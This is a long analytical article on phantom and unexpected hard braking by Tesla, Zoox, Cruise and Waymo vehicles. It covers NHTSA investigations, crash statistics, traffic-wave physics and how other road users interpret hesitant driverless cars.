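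Both his argument and the complaints could be right. A car without radar can't brake in response to a radar echo from a bridge. But in a camera image, a dark shadow across a bright lane can look like an object. A shadow returns no radar echo, so radar might have corrected the error. The many complaints about sunny roads with shadows fit this explanation, though they don't prove it. NHTSA evidently considered it early on, since in May 2022 it asked how Tesla had tested its cars against shadow patterns, glare near the horizon and metal bridges.

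Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 (2022.4.5.1 and 2022.4.5.17). According to NHTSA, they targeted parts of the programming that affect unexpected deceleration. The closing summary mentions the updates and then the later fall in incidents, but it doesn't describe what the updates changed or credit them with the fall. NHTSA's count of complaints more than doubled between mid-February and early May 2022. Some of those complaints may have described braking from before the updates, so they are weak evidence that the updates failed. The updates probably helped, and later versions of the software probably helped further, since two releases in early 2022 are unlikely to explain a drop that continued through 2025.

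### Fewer missed hazards, more false positives

Any system that brakes for hazards has to act on uncertain evidence. In a simple version, the software scores how likely each scene is to contain a hazard and brakes when the score passes a threshold. A stopped truck in full view scores high and an empty road scores low. A faint dark shape seen half a second after the car comes over a hill might be a shadow or a truck tyre, so it scores in between.

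If engineers lower the threshold, the car hits fewer tyres but brakes for more shadows, and raising it does the reverse. They can't reduce both errors by moving a given detector's threshold, because some shadows score higher than some tyres.

Engineers have good reason to set the threshold for braking low. Let *p* be the probability that a hazard is present, *M* the harm from missing a real one, and *F* the harm from braking for nothing. Braking is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If, for illustration, missing a hazard were 1,000 times as harmful as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance of a hazard exceeds 1 in 1,001. About 1,000 in every 1,001 scenes that only just pass that threshold would contain no hazard.

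An engineer could therefore set the threshold sensibly and still build a car that often brakes for nothing. *F* will be small if it includes only the discomfort of the people in the car. Including the risk to a following car makes *F* larger, especially when that car is close, and so calls for a higher threshold. A rule that ignores the traffic behind will brake too readily when another car is following closely, which is when needless braking is most dangerous.

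Rembrandt Groenewegen, a traffic specialist at the Dutch insurer DAS, says in Autoblog.nl's *Verkeersspecialist slaat alarm* that the systems in cars on the market are also designed to brake too early rather than too late. He says they misinterpret shadows, viaducts, bright sunlight and pedestrians close to the road. He is speaking about phantom braking in general, not about the cars in PE22002.

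The way to avoid the trade-off is to build a detector that is better at telling shadows from tyres, which Tesla claimed to have done with its cameras. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reported from Karpathy's talk that the camera-only system had higher precision and recall than its predecessor. Precision is the share of detections that are real, and recall is the share of real hazards that the system detects. Moving a threshold usually improves one and worsens the other, so a gain in both would point to a better detector.

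But precision depends on how common hazards are in the test. A hypothetical detector might find 99% of hazards and raise a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 harmless scenes. In a test with 1,000 hazards and 1,000 harmless scenes, it makes 990 correct detections and 1 false one, so its precision is 99.9%. On a road where only 1 scene in 10,000 contains a hazard, the same detector raises about ten false alarms for each hazard it finds, and its precision drops to 9%. A company can therefore report excellent results from a test set full of hazards and still receive thousands of complaints from drivers on quiet highways.

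Engineers can also require the detector to find the same hazard several times in a row before the car brakes. This filters out brief errors, such as a flicker of glare in a single image, but it delays braking. At ten images a second, waiting for five detections takes about half a second, during which a car at 70 mph (113 km/h) travels almost 16 metres. A shadow that stays in view for several seconds would still pass the check.

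### How a rare error adds up

An error can be extremely rare for each decision and still happen every day, because the software makes so many decisions. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Tesla or NHTSA. Suppose the software decides whether to brake for a hazard ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If each decision has a 1 in 10 million chance of a false positive, the car will brake for nothing once every 278 hours on average.

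A driver who uses the system for one hour a day would experience phantom braking about once every nine months, and might dismiss it. If all 695,000 cars in the investigation used the system for an hour a day, they would together make about 25 billion decisions. That would produce some 2,500 phantom brakings every day, many of them with another vehicle behind. To reduce that to one a day, Tesla would have to cut the chance of a false positive per decision to about 1 in 25 billion.

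At 2,500 a day, the fleet would have more events in 11 days than NHTSA and Tesla received reports of in more than four years. The complaint counts can't show whether the real rate was far lower than in the example or owners reported only a small fraction of events.

The example also wrongly treats each decision as independent. If a shadow under a bridge causes one false positive, it will probably cause another a tenth of a second later, and perhaps again the next afternoon when the sun is in the same position. False positives therefore come in clusters, so the same total number of errors would produce fewer separate brakings. But an owner whose commute passes such a bridge might experience one every sunny day, while others never do. This may be why some owners complained of constant braking in cars that others found satisfactory.

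### Fear of being hit from behind

Many of the owners who complained in 2022 said they had feared a rear-end crash on a freeway, according to WHYY. The owner in Austin wrote that the braking was unsafe for the people in the car and for "those who might be following behind me". Some also said Tesla had dismissed the problem and called the braking normal.

NHTSA found no crashes, injuries or deaths among the 25,900 reports. It called the conditions "concerning to the drivers" but noted that the cars stayed in their lanes and that the gap to the vehicles behind didn't shrink enough to cause a collision. With few new incidents coming in, it closed the case, citing a "low demonstrated hazard".

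The absence of crashes is good evidence that a single phantom braking event rarely leads to a crash. Under a common statistical rule, an event that has not happened in *n* independent trials probably has a true rate below 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 25,900 reports, this gives an upper limit of about 1 crash in 8,600 events. The reports are not a random sample, but that arguably strengthens the point, since an owner whose car has been hit has more reason to complain than one who was only frightened.

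Some crashes could still have gone uncounted. If the driver directly behind the Tesla stopped in time but the next one did not, the Tesla's owner might have driven on without noticing. After a rear-end collision, the police may blame the following driver for driving too close. It can also be hard to prove that the software braked and not the driver, because the manufacturer holds the data. Lawyers at the insurer DAS told Autoblog.nl that it can take a court order to obtain the data. DAS has dealt with a claim in which a car braked hard for a falling twig and another vehicle ran into it. This is a single claim, reported secondhand, and the braking was much harder than in the typical PE22002 case, but it shows that the owners' fear was plausible.

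NHTSA was probably right that the typical slowdown in these cars posed little danger, particularly once incidents had become rare. But it wrote in its closing summary that closing the case "does not constitute a finding" that no safety-related defect exists, and it can take further action if circumstances warrant it. In the summary, NHTSA also judged the braking only by its danger. A following driver who had to brake hard because a Tesla slowed for no reason appears in the counts only if the Tesla's owner mentioned it.

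Two months after NHTSA closed its investigation, Lambert (2026) reported on a fatal crash in Florida involving a Model 3 that had stopped in a live lane of the I-4 motorway. The Tesla's driver died, and Tesla's data indicated that driver assistance was engaged. State troopers could not say why the car had stopped, so nobody has shown that this was phantom braking. NHTSA based its finding of a low hazard in PE22002 on cars that slowed down and carried on, so the finding offers little reassurance about a car that comes to a standstill on a motorway.

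## Robotaxis that braked hard, and the traffic behind them

NHTSA found no crashes among the 25,900 reports of phantom braking by Teslas. But when it investigated unexpected hard braking by cars from Zoox and Cruise, two companies that were developing robotaxis (self-driving taxis), it found that the cars had contributed to 14 collisions. Seven of these caused injuries, and all seven involved what NHTSA calls a vulnerable road user, meaning someone without a car body for protection, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist.

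### Two motorcycle crashes in five days

Zoox, owned by Amazon, builds robotaxis without traditional manual controls. It also tests its software in Toyota Highlanders with a safety driver at the wheel who can take over. In April 2024, motorcyclists ran into the back of two of these Highlanders within five days.

The first crash happened in Las Vegas on 24 April. According to Zoox's chronology for NHTSA, the software braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside the car while a motorcyclist behind was speeding up, apparently to overtake. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the fault could occur when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The motorcyclist may well have seen the cyclist, but had little reason to expect the car to brake for someone who was not in front of it.

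In San Francisco on 28 April, a motorcyclist riding between lanes of traffic came up fast behind a Highlander and crossed from the left of its lane to the right. The software predicted a collision, incorrectly according to Zoox, and braked hard. Although braking gives a car more room to avoid a hazard ahead, it leaves less room for someone approaching from behind. If the motorcyclist would otherwise have passed safely, as Zoox's account implies, the braking caused the crash.

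NHTSA opened an investigation on 10 May into two rear-end collisions involving Zoox vehicles. Both crashes caused minor injuries and happened in daylight, in conditions the software was supposed to handle, according to NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024). In a letter quoted in Silicon UK's *US Regulator Asks For More Data In Zoox Self-Driving Probe*, the agency told Zoox that the risk was particularly acute for road users behind the car, who were "unable to reasonably anticipate or react to the unexpected sudden braking".

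Zoox then used thresholds such as the rate of deceleration to identify when its software had braked hard, and sent NHTSA the data. NHTSA concluded from the data that Zoox cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries (*Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles*, 2025). One of the four fell outside the standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, so NHTSA might never have counted it without requesting the data.

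Zoox filed a recall for 258 vehicles on 13 March 2025, and NHTSA closed the investigation on 31 March. The remedy was a software update that Zoox had already installed. The test cars received it on 30 July 2024 and the driverless ones by 7 November that year.

Zoox had argued that neither fault was a defect, since the situations behind them were unlikely and the harm was slight. It told NHTSA that neither fault had recurred after 28 April 2024 and that its driverless cars had never shown them. But Zoox introduced a temporary measure the day after each crash and updated the test cars about three months later, so the lack of further incidents is little evidence of how the original software would have behaved. Two crashes in five days in such a small fleet also cast doubt on the claim that these situations are rare.

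### Cruise cars that braked for people behind them

Similar crashes had happened before the one in San Francisco. NHTSA had been investigating Cruise, a self-driving car company backed by General Motors, since 12 December 2022. The agency had received three reports of collisions in which a road user came up quickly from behind and the Cruise car braked hard in response. A safety driver was in the driver's seat each time, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024). Safety drivers can step in when a car fails to brake, but they have little chance of cancelling hard braking that lasts only a second or two.

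Cruise gave three possible causes for the braking. The software could mispredict where someone close behind was about to go. For example, a motorcyclist who is starting to pull out is briefly still heading for the car's bumper, so software that simply extends the current path will predict a collision. The sensors could also become less precise when another road user was very close. Finally, the software could be responding to a supposed risk ahead, much as the Teslas did, rather than to the person behind.

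The first two causes only arise when someone is close behind. A Cruise car that misjudged a close follower therefore always had someone behind it who could hit it, whereas a Tesla that brakes for a shadow may have no car behind it.

NHTSA closed its case on Cruise on 20 August 2024. The closing document, *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), lists 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which Cruise cars contributed.

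| | Tesla | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | 695,000 | 1,194 | 258 |
| Events counted | 25,900 reports | 7,632 hard brakings | No figure given |
| Crashes | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Crashes with injuries | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Outcome | Closed without a recall | Recall | Recall |

For Cruise, that is about one crash for every 763 hard brakings. Based on the Tesla reports, Tesla's rate appears to be below one in 8,600, but the two aren't directly comparable because Cruise's data include only braking that passed certain thresholds, while many of the Tesla slowdowns were probably mild. NHTSA also counted Cruise's hard brakings without assessing whether each was appropriate, so the total includes times when the car was right to brake. If needless braking caused most of the crashes, its crash rate was higher than one in 763.

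Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and filed the recall to settle the matter. It identified eight possibly related collisions between June 2021 and October 2023. It also said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, but the recall report doesn't give the rates. Even if Cruise was right, hard braking with no visible cause could be more dangerous each time it happens, because a person who brakes hard has usually seen something that the driver behind can see too.

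The remedy was again software already installed on the cars. Cruise had updated the perception, prediction and planning software during 2023 and during a pause in operations that lasted until May 2024. NHTSA accepted Cruise's data showing fewer hard-braking incidents afterwards.

In the same investigation, NHTSA also looked at Cruise cars that had stopped and could not continue. None of the cases it reviewed had led to a crash or an injury. The agency said the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether others could detect it, which the automatic hazard lights made easier. A driver behind a car that brakes suddenly gets less warning, with only the brake lights as a signal and very little time to react.

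### Stopping for harmless objects

Zoox blamed the braking in Las Vegas on an over-cautious reaction to a real cyclist, and nothing in its account suggests that the sensors misjudged where the cyclist was. A better detector would have found the same cyclist and the car would still have braked, so the remedy is different from the one for a car that brakes for a shadow.

Researchers at UC Irvine (2022) found similar overcaution in planners from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. Cardboard boxes and bicycles at the side of the road made vehicles stop permanently on empty roads and at intersections. In another test, cars reacted to a nonexistent threat and failed to change lanes as planned. Ziwen Wan, the study's lead author, said that developers understandably make planners very cautious, but that this can turn a car into an obstruction or worse. The tests are four years old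 and did not cover the private software of companies such as Waymo or Zoox, so they can't show how often a commercial robotaxi does this.

Waymo's crashes suggest that commercial software also tends to err towards caution. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of the company's more serious crashes, concludes that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo did make a mistake, it was nearly always too cautious. One Waymo, for example, stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

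Caution seems to make the cars safer overall. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities, based on data through the end of 2025. This is the company's own figure, but the benefit would be sizeable even if the estimate were far off. Making the cars brake less readily to protect the traffic behind could easily do more harm than good. It would be safer to keep them as cautious about what is ahead, but have the planner check who is behind before it chooses how hard to brake. If a cyclist at the edge of a crosswalk might ride out, easing off early may be enough, and it gives a motorcyclist behind time to respond.

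### Test drivers with whiplash

Hard braking can also hurt people inside the car without a collision. Test drivers at Waymo and Zoox suffered at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. The figure comes from records of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, which the news site TechCrunch used in a report in late summer 2026.

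Eleven of the injuries were at Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo. They occurred in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025, and aggressive braking caused most of them, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. In Phoenix, unexplained braking left one test driver off work for over 150 days. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* adds that the injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, and that some of the Waymo injuries happened in service depots.

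The cars often braked for debris that was not there, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Zoox contractors told TechCrunch that the driving software sometimes shut down, which made the car stop suddenly. A better detector or a less cautious planner would not prevent these shutdowns, because they are not caused by misjudging the road.

The records leave a lot out. Only establishments with at least 100 employees in certain industries must submit details of each injury, according to OSHA's *Final Rule to Improve Tracking*, so a small contractor's injuries may never appear. OSHA began collecting these details in 2024, according to its *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data*, and there are few years to compare. Employers have until 2 March to submit the previous year's cases, so reports of further injuries at Zoox during 2026 rest on TechCrunch's sources inside the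 company.

The records also don't include the cars' mileage. Gizmodo notes that injuries rose as the companies, Waymo in particular, drove more test miles in new cities, and more driving would produce more injuries even if the software stayed the same. Without mileage, nobody can tell from these figures whether the braking is getting better or worse, or which company's cars brake more gently. Some of the braking may also have been justified.

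Even so, a needless brake can injure the people in the car, and at least one of these drivers was hurt badly enough to miss months of work. None of these cases would appear in NHTSA's crash reports unless the car also hit something or was hit.

### How much of the gap a slowdown uses up

The danger a slowdown poses to the following car depends largely on how quickly its driver responds. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the front car suddenly slows by 6 m/s (about 13 mph), which is within the range that Tesla owners typically reported. The driver behind brakes in the same way, but 1.5 seconds later.

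For those 1.5 seconds the follower is always at the speed that the front car had 1.5 seconds earlier. By the time both cars are doing 24 m/s, the gap has shrunk by the lost speed multiplied by the delay:

6 m/s × 1.5 s = 9 m

A driver who was adjusting the radio and took 3 seconds to start braking would lose 18 m of her gap. If she had been following at 15 m, she would hit the car in front. If that car slowed by 6 m/s over one second, her gap would close just as she started to brake, and she would hit it with a speed difference of 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h.

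At 30 m/s, a car covers 15 m in half a second. A driver who keeps the commonly recommended two-second gap has 60 m, and would have to ignore the slower car for 10 seconds before reaching it. This supports NHTSA's view that the typical Tesla slowdown posed little danger. Drivers who follow closely or look away face most of the danger, and one who does both can crash during a slowdown that most of the others barely notice.

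The formula assumes that the follower brakes as hard as the car in front. Many drivers would not, at least at first, because they can see no reason for the braking. If the front car loses its 6 m/s in one second and the follower, after a normal delay of 1.5 seconds, takes three seconds to lose the same speed, the gap shrinks by another 6 m, for a total of 15 m. A follower who started 15 m behind would just touch the car ahead. Sudden braking is therefore worse than gradual braking for the same loss of speed, because it is harder for the follower to match.

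Motorcyclists who are about to overtake are in an even worse position. Suppose a rider is 15 m behind a car and travelling 5 m/s faster. If the car holds its speed, the rider closes half the gap in 1.5 seconds and still has room to move across. If the car loses 6 m/s in the first second, only 1.5 m is left after 1.5 seconds, and the rider is closing at 11 m/s. No motorcycle's brakes could prevent a collision in that distance. These numbers are illustrative, but the situation resembles the Las Vegas crash.

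Braking uses up the same gap behind the car whether the software is reacting to a shadow or braking on purpose, as one research planner did to test whether a driver was paying attention. The software can take the space behind into account, because its sensors can measure the gap and how fast it is closing, which is more than most human drivers know when they brake.

### How a slowdown grows along a line of cars

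The driver directly behind may cope easily and still cause a bigger slowdown for the driver behind her. Once she has lost 9 m of her gap, she may want it back, which means driving more slowly than the car in front for a while. If she drives 1 m/s slower than that car for 9 seconds, she regains the 9 m, but her speed has dropped by 7 m/s in total, while the car in front slowed by only 6 m/s.

Traffic engineers describe this with a gain, which is the size of the speed dip in one car divided by the size of the dip in the car ahead. Her gain is 7/6, or about 1.17. A line of cars has string stability if speed changes shrink as they pass from car to car, which requires a gain below 1. If every car has the same gain *g* and the first car's speed dips by *A*, the dip in the car *n* places behind it is:

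*A* × *g*ⁿ

If each car slows by 1.1 times as much as the one ahead (a gain of 1.1), a 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) drop in speed grows to 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or roughly 5.2 m/s, ten cars back. With a gain of 0.9, it shrinks to 0.7 m/s. In a line travelling at 30 m/s with a gain of 1.1 throughout, the same initial drop would force the 29th car behind to stop.

In practice, a car's gain varies with how quickly the speed changes. A car may smooth out a jerk that lasts a second but amplify a slow wave that takes half a minute. Engineers therefore test a range of frequencies. Under the usual strict definition, a car is string stable only if its gain doesn't exceed 1 at any of them, because the part of a disturbance at a frequency with a higher gain keeps growing while the rest dies away.

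A longer following gap makes overbraking less likely. A driver who aims to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead wants a gap of 45 m at 30 m/s and 36 m at 24 m/s. If the car ahead slows from 30 to 24 m/s and the gap shrinks by 9 m before she matches its speed, she already has the gap she wants and doesn't need to slow further. A driver who reacts just as slowly but follows at half a second is much more likely to overbrake.

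### Three experiments with lines of cars

In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues from several Japanese universities showed that a line of cars can jam without any hazard. Plus' *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model* describes how they put 22 cars on a 230-metre single-lane circuit and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. Traffic flowed smoothly at first, but then a wave of slow traffic formed and travelled backwards around the ring. Cars caught in it almost stopped, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch up with the car in front.

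The circuit had no junctions, lane closures or hills to cause the jam. Small variations in speed were enough because the cars were so close together. Each had about 10.5 m of road, including its own length, which left a gap of roughly 6 m, or 0.7 seconds at that speed. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009), by the same group, reports that the cars ran evenly for roughly 10 minutes before the jam appeared. Dense traffic can therefore flow smoothly when it is close to jamming, and a needless touch of the brakes might be enough to cause a jam. On an emptier road, the effect of the same touch would probably fade within a few cars.

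A ring exaggerates the effect in one respect, because a wave travelling backwards eventually returns to the driver who started it and can grow again. On an ordinary road, the wave keeps moving upstream and may die out where traffic thins.

Human drivers caused the waves in Japan. Software might do better because it reacts faster and doesn't get distracted. Gunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, using seven 2018 models from two makes. Adaptive cruise control is the general name for systems like Tesla's Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. Each test car used its own system to follow a lead car that varied its speed, and the team recorded more than 1,200 miles of driving. They then fitted a mathematical model to each car's responses to calculate whether a disturbance would grow.

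All seven cars were string unstable. The team then checked the result for one model by driving a line of identical cars with cruise control on. The lead car slowed by 6 mph, and the slowdown grew to 25 mph by the end of the line, where the last car's cruise control switched itself off. If each car had amplified the slowdown by a factor of 1.1, it would have taken 15 cars to grow that much. The line was shorter than that, so the average amplification per car must have been higher.

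Each of these cars responded to a real slowdown ahead, not a false detection, and worked normally as far as its owner could tell. The fault becomes visible only when several of them drive in a line, much as Waymo's horn rule caused no trouble until many Waymos shared a parking lot. A phantom brake at the front of such a line would cause more disruption at the back than at the front.

However, the cars are now eight years old, and manufacturers have had time to improve their software. The results are good evidence about 2018 models and a reason to measure current ones, but they don't show that cars sold in 2026 amplify traffic waves.

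Stern and colleagues (2018) showed that software can also calm traffic. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, they repeated the ring experiment with more than 20 cars and let the human drivers produce a wave. One car, about 5% of the traffic, then switched to automatic speed control, which was designed to hold a steady speed close to the traffic's average instead of copying each change in the car ahead.

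To hold a constant speed, the controlled car needs spare room in front. If the car ahead drives 2 m/s below the average speed for 4 seconds, the gap shrinks by 8 m, and it opens again when that car speeds up. If the controlled car has 8 m to spare, it doesn't have to brake, and the driver behind sees it moving at a constant speed. In the experiment, the waves faded, hard braking fell from about nine times per vehicle per kilometre to 2.5 or fewer, and fuel use dropped by as much as 40%.

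On a road with several lanes, other drivers might cut into the gap, which nobody could do on a single-lane ring. None of the three experiments included a robotaxi, and traffic lights on city streets break up lines of cars before a wave gets far. The experiments are more relevant to freeways, where lines are longer and Waymo's cars now drive. A robotaxi there could smooth the traffic behind it by keeping a generous gap and slowing down gently, but braking hard for no reason would start a new wave.

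## Hesitating, stopping and edging forward: what other people read into it

A self-driving car can confuse people even when it is moving at walking pace, without braking hard. In *The Halting problem*, Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen (2023) analysed videos of self-driving cars in ordinary traffic and found that the cars had particular trouble deciding when to give way and when to go.

Companies keep most of their driving data secret, so the team turned to YouTube. They used 18 hours of footage from 70 videos that enthusiasts had filmed from the back seat while trying out the cars, according to University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction, had previously collected 93 similar videos, but most showed Tesla's Autopilot and only nine showed Google's self-driving cars, according to Vice's *Driving Is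 Social, Autonomous Cars Aren’t, Argues Computer Scientist*.

The researchers studied short sequences in depth instead of counting events across many hours. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes this approach in a related project, for which Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode self-driving shuttle buses and filmed them from several angles. Researchers on that project replay the recordings, pick out moments when an interaction goes wrong and annotate what each party does, so they can see, for instance, whether a pedestrian waved before or after a car stopped. This method is good for finding out how a misunderstanding develops, but it can't show how common misunderstandings are, particularly with YouTube footage, because enthusiasts choose what to film and upload.

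### An 11-second stop

One video shows a family of four at the kerb of a residential street in the United States, at a spot with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car approaches and slows down. The two adults wave it on, but it stops next to them and stays there for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, but then the car starts moving and they jump back onto the pavement. Someone in the back seat rolls down the window and shouts an apology, explaining that the car is self-driving.

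The family behaved sensibly throughout. The adults offered the car priority, but it stopped, which looked like a refusal. It waited for 11 seconds, long enough to cross most residential streets at a normal walking pace. A human driver who waits that long beside pedestrians has almost certainly decided to let them go first, so the family went.

The car's decision log is not public, so the reasons for its behaviour have to be inferred. The software had probably detected four pedestrians close to the road and slowed the car in case they stepped out. Brown says it didn't understand their signals. While the family stood still, the software's estimate of the chance that they would cross may have fallen until it was low enough for the car to set off. If so, the car moved because the family had waited, although they had taken its waiting as a sign that they could go. Brown's description of the car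 as "driving into" the people it had stopped for is too strong, since the university's account mentions no contact.

### Starting at the same time

Self-driving cars have similar trouble at the American four-way stop, a junction where every driver must stop and the first to arrive normally goes first. According to Stockholm University, Brown found that the cars stop and take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes one starts at the same time as another car, then stops again.

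Suppose a driver arrives just after a self-driving car and waits for it to take its turn. It doesn't move, so after a couple of seconds she assumes it is letting her go and releases the brake. Meanwhile, her car has been still long enough for the software to predict that she will stay put, so the self-driving car starts too. Its sensors detect her movement and it stops. She has seen it start, so she also stops, and both cars are waiting again.

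How often this repeats depends on timing. As a rough illustration, suppose both cars start at a random moment within 2 seconds of stopping, and they block each other if they start less than half a second apart. The chance of a clash is 1 − (1 − 0.5/2)², or about 44%. For two clashes in a row it is 19%, and for three in a row 8%. Two human drivers can break the cycle when one waves or keeps rolling, but a car that stops at every sign of movement and doesn't recognise a wave can only try again.

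### Five elements of movement

Brown, Eric Laurier and Erik Vinkhuyzen also used video of traffic in India, Spain, France, Chile and the United States to study how people usually avoid these standoffs. They identified five elements of movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Brown explains in *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* that road users combine these to make and accept offers, make requests, and show urgency and preferences. The table gives everyday examples of how road users can offer or take priority with each element.

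| Element | Offering priority | Accepting or claiming it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Leaving extra room ahead for a car from a side road | Pulling into that room |
| Speed | Slowing well before a narrow stretch of road | Holding speed or accelerating |
| Position | Waiting some way behind the line | Edging over the line |
| Indicating | Signalling towards the kerb so that the car behind can pass | Signalling towards a gap before moving into it |
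| Stopping | Stopping where no rule requires it | Setting off promptly once the other driver has stopped |

Problems arise when a car's speed and position send conflicting signals. A self-driving car might slow down because a pedestrian could step out, then creep forward because a parked van blocks its sensors' view. The engineers may have had good reasons for both movements, and some experimental planning software edges forward to gain information, but the pedestrian has to guess whether the car is giving way or going first.

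According to Brown, the cars in the videos most often respond to an unusual situation by stopping, even one as minor as a slow driver at a four-way stop or a slightly misplaced traffic cone. He partly blames the broad categories into which software sorts people. The software classes both someone marching in a demonstration and someone running after a bus as pedestrians, although a human driver would expect them to behave very differently. He also doubts that engineers can prepare for every unusual situation, because new ones will keep turning up.

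People interpret a stopped car differently depending on where it stops. The family at the kerb took the stop as an invitation. At a four-way stop, a car that doesn't move when its turn comes seems to be refusing the priority others have given it. If there is traffic behind it, the car becomes an obstruction. Fortune's *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers* (2023) quotes a social media post about six Cruise cars that sat at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes in January 2023, two of them on the wrong side of the road. Traffic stopped, and according to the post people "didn't know what to do".

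Brown writes that human drivers resolve such misunderstandings with gestures, glances or the horn, and that driverless cars can do none of these. Brown is wrong about the horn, which Google's cars were already using in 2016. But a honk would not have helped the family, who needed to know whether the car would stay where it was.

Pelikan argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode", so a car that stops to show uncertainty can create new problems. She says it should go promptly when people make room for it. That would have worked when the adults waved, but it is riskier as a general rule. Software that mistakes a greeting for permission to go could drive the car at someone, while missing a real offer usually wastes only a few seconds. A cautious stop works best if the car stays stopped until the people in front of it have clearly crossed or turned away.

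### What people who live near the cars report

Interviews can cover months of encounters rather than the individual ones shown in the videos. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people in US cities where driverless cars operate. They recruited most through an agency and excluded anyone who had never encountered the cars as a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or driver. Seven came from a Reddit forum about self-driving cars and two more through those seven, so the sample probably has a higher share of enthusiasts than the general public. The interviews were held online and planned to last about 45 minutes.

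The team counted how many people mentioned each theme. One person could mention several, including themes that seem to contradict each other.

| What participants described | People, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| Cautious or hesitant driving that follows the rules | 32 |
| A car that got stuck or blocked traffic | 27 |
| Human-like or natural driving | 23 |
| No unsafe encounter | 22 |
| Uncertainty about the car's next move | 18 |
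| More frustration or anger in certain situations | 17 |
| Driving unlike a human's | 11 |
| A sudden stop, after which the car soon moved on | 7 |

About half the participants had seen or heard of a car getting stuck, which suggests that the stops in Brown's videos are not just a product of what enthusiasts upload. One person saw a driverless car stop in the middle of an intersection to wait for another car to turn left, but the other car couldn't turn and traffic built up. A passenger described sitting in a Waymo on a crosswalk for a full traffic light cycle while people asked what it was doing.

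Participants also said they watched the cars' movements for clues, and 17 talked about responding when a car changed speed or stopped. One said they would be more likely to step in front of a car that was slowing down. Another said the cars don't really communicate except by creeping ahead. A cyclist found it frustrating when a car kept moving slowly towards them instead of stopping. Another cyclist noticed that a car had stopped about 2 feet away from them at a red light, where human drivers usually leave about 5 feet.

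The 23 people who found the driving human-like, though, tended to treat the cars as they would any other. One was so used to driverless cars that they saw one as just "another car on the road", even though they recalled a turning driverless car that had failed to slow down while they were crossing a street on a run.

The counts show what came up in conversation, not how often it happens on the road. People remember a blocked junction better than many uneventful crossings. Some of their stories were also about Teslas with driver assistance. Nordhoff and colleagues found correlations between what the cars did, such as getting stuck, and how people felt and behaved. With more than 50 themes compared in pairs, some correlations would appear by chance, so the individual accounts are more useful.

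### When braking is welcome

Drivers do not generally object to a car that slows down for them. Ehrhardt (2025), in *Please let me merge*, studied what happens when a car on a slip road has to find a gap in motorway traffic. She ran an online video study and a driving simulator study in Germany, then repeated the simulator study in the UK. In the simulator, participants met cars that behaved in different ways and rated how critical and how cooperative each encounter felt. Some cars had an external display identifying them as automated.

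Participants preferred the other car to brake, and they liked slow lane changes in the middle of the acceleration lane. These preferences held whether or not the car was labelled as automated. They rated automated cars the same as ordinary ones or more favourably. The label usually made no difference to how participants drove, but in one situation they left more distance to the automated car.

These results make prejudice against machines an unlikely explanation for the trouble at four-way stops. A more likely reason is that other drivers can see why a car brakes on a slip road, where one driver needs a gap and the other makes one, but not why it slows at a junction for a pedestrian whom nobody else considers a hazard. But Ehrhardt's participants were in a simulator or watching videos, where a misjudgement could not hurt them, and people might be less generous towards automated cars on a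 real motorway.

In her final study, on how the same courtesy feels from inside the car, users of a system that slows down to let another automated car merge accepted small reductions in speed but liked medium or large ones less. A company that wants to please its passengers therefore has a reason to limit how much its cars give way, even if people outside would welcome more.

Pedestrians have a harder task than drivers on a slip road because they must judge an approaching car's speed from the side of the road. They tend to accept shorter time gaps when a car is going faster, perhaps because they judge partly by distance. A car 30 m away arrives in 3.6 seconds at 30 km/h but 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h.

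How hard a car brakes also affects how much time other people have to interpret it. From 30 km/h, a car that brakes at a gentle 1 m/s² takes 8.3 seconds and 35 m to stop. At 3 m/s², it takes 2.8 seconds and 12 m. The gentle stop gives a pedestrian more warning, but the car spends several seconds moving slowly, and someone unsure whether it will stop may wave it on, as the family did. Gentle braking works best if the software can also recognise responses such as a wave.

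### Do people get used to it?

People may learn to allow for the way these cars drive, as they do with buses and learner drivers. The cars in a fleet may be easier to get used to than human drivers, because they all run much the same software. In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, 24 people talked about the cars becoming familiar. One had found them "a little unsettling" at first. Another felt safe crossing in front of them because an approaching car "always slows down the same way".

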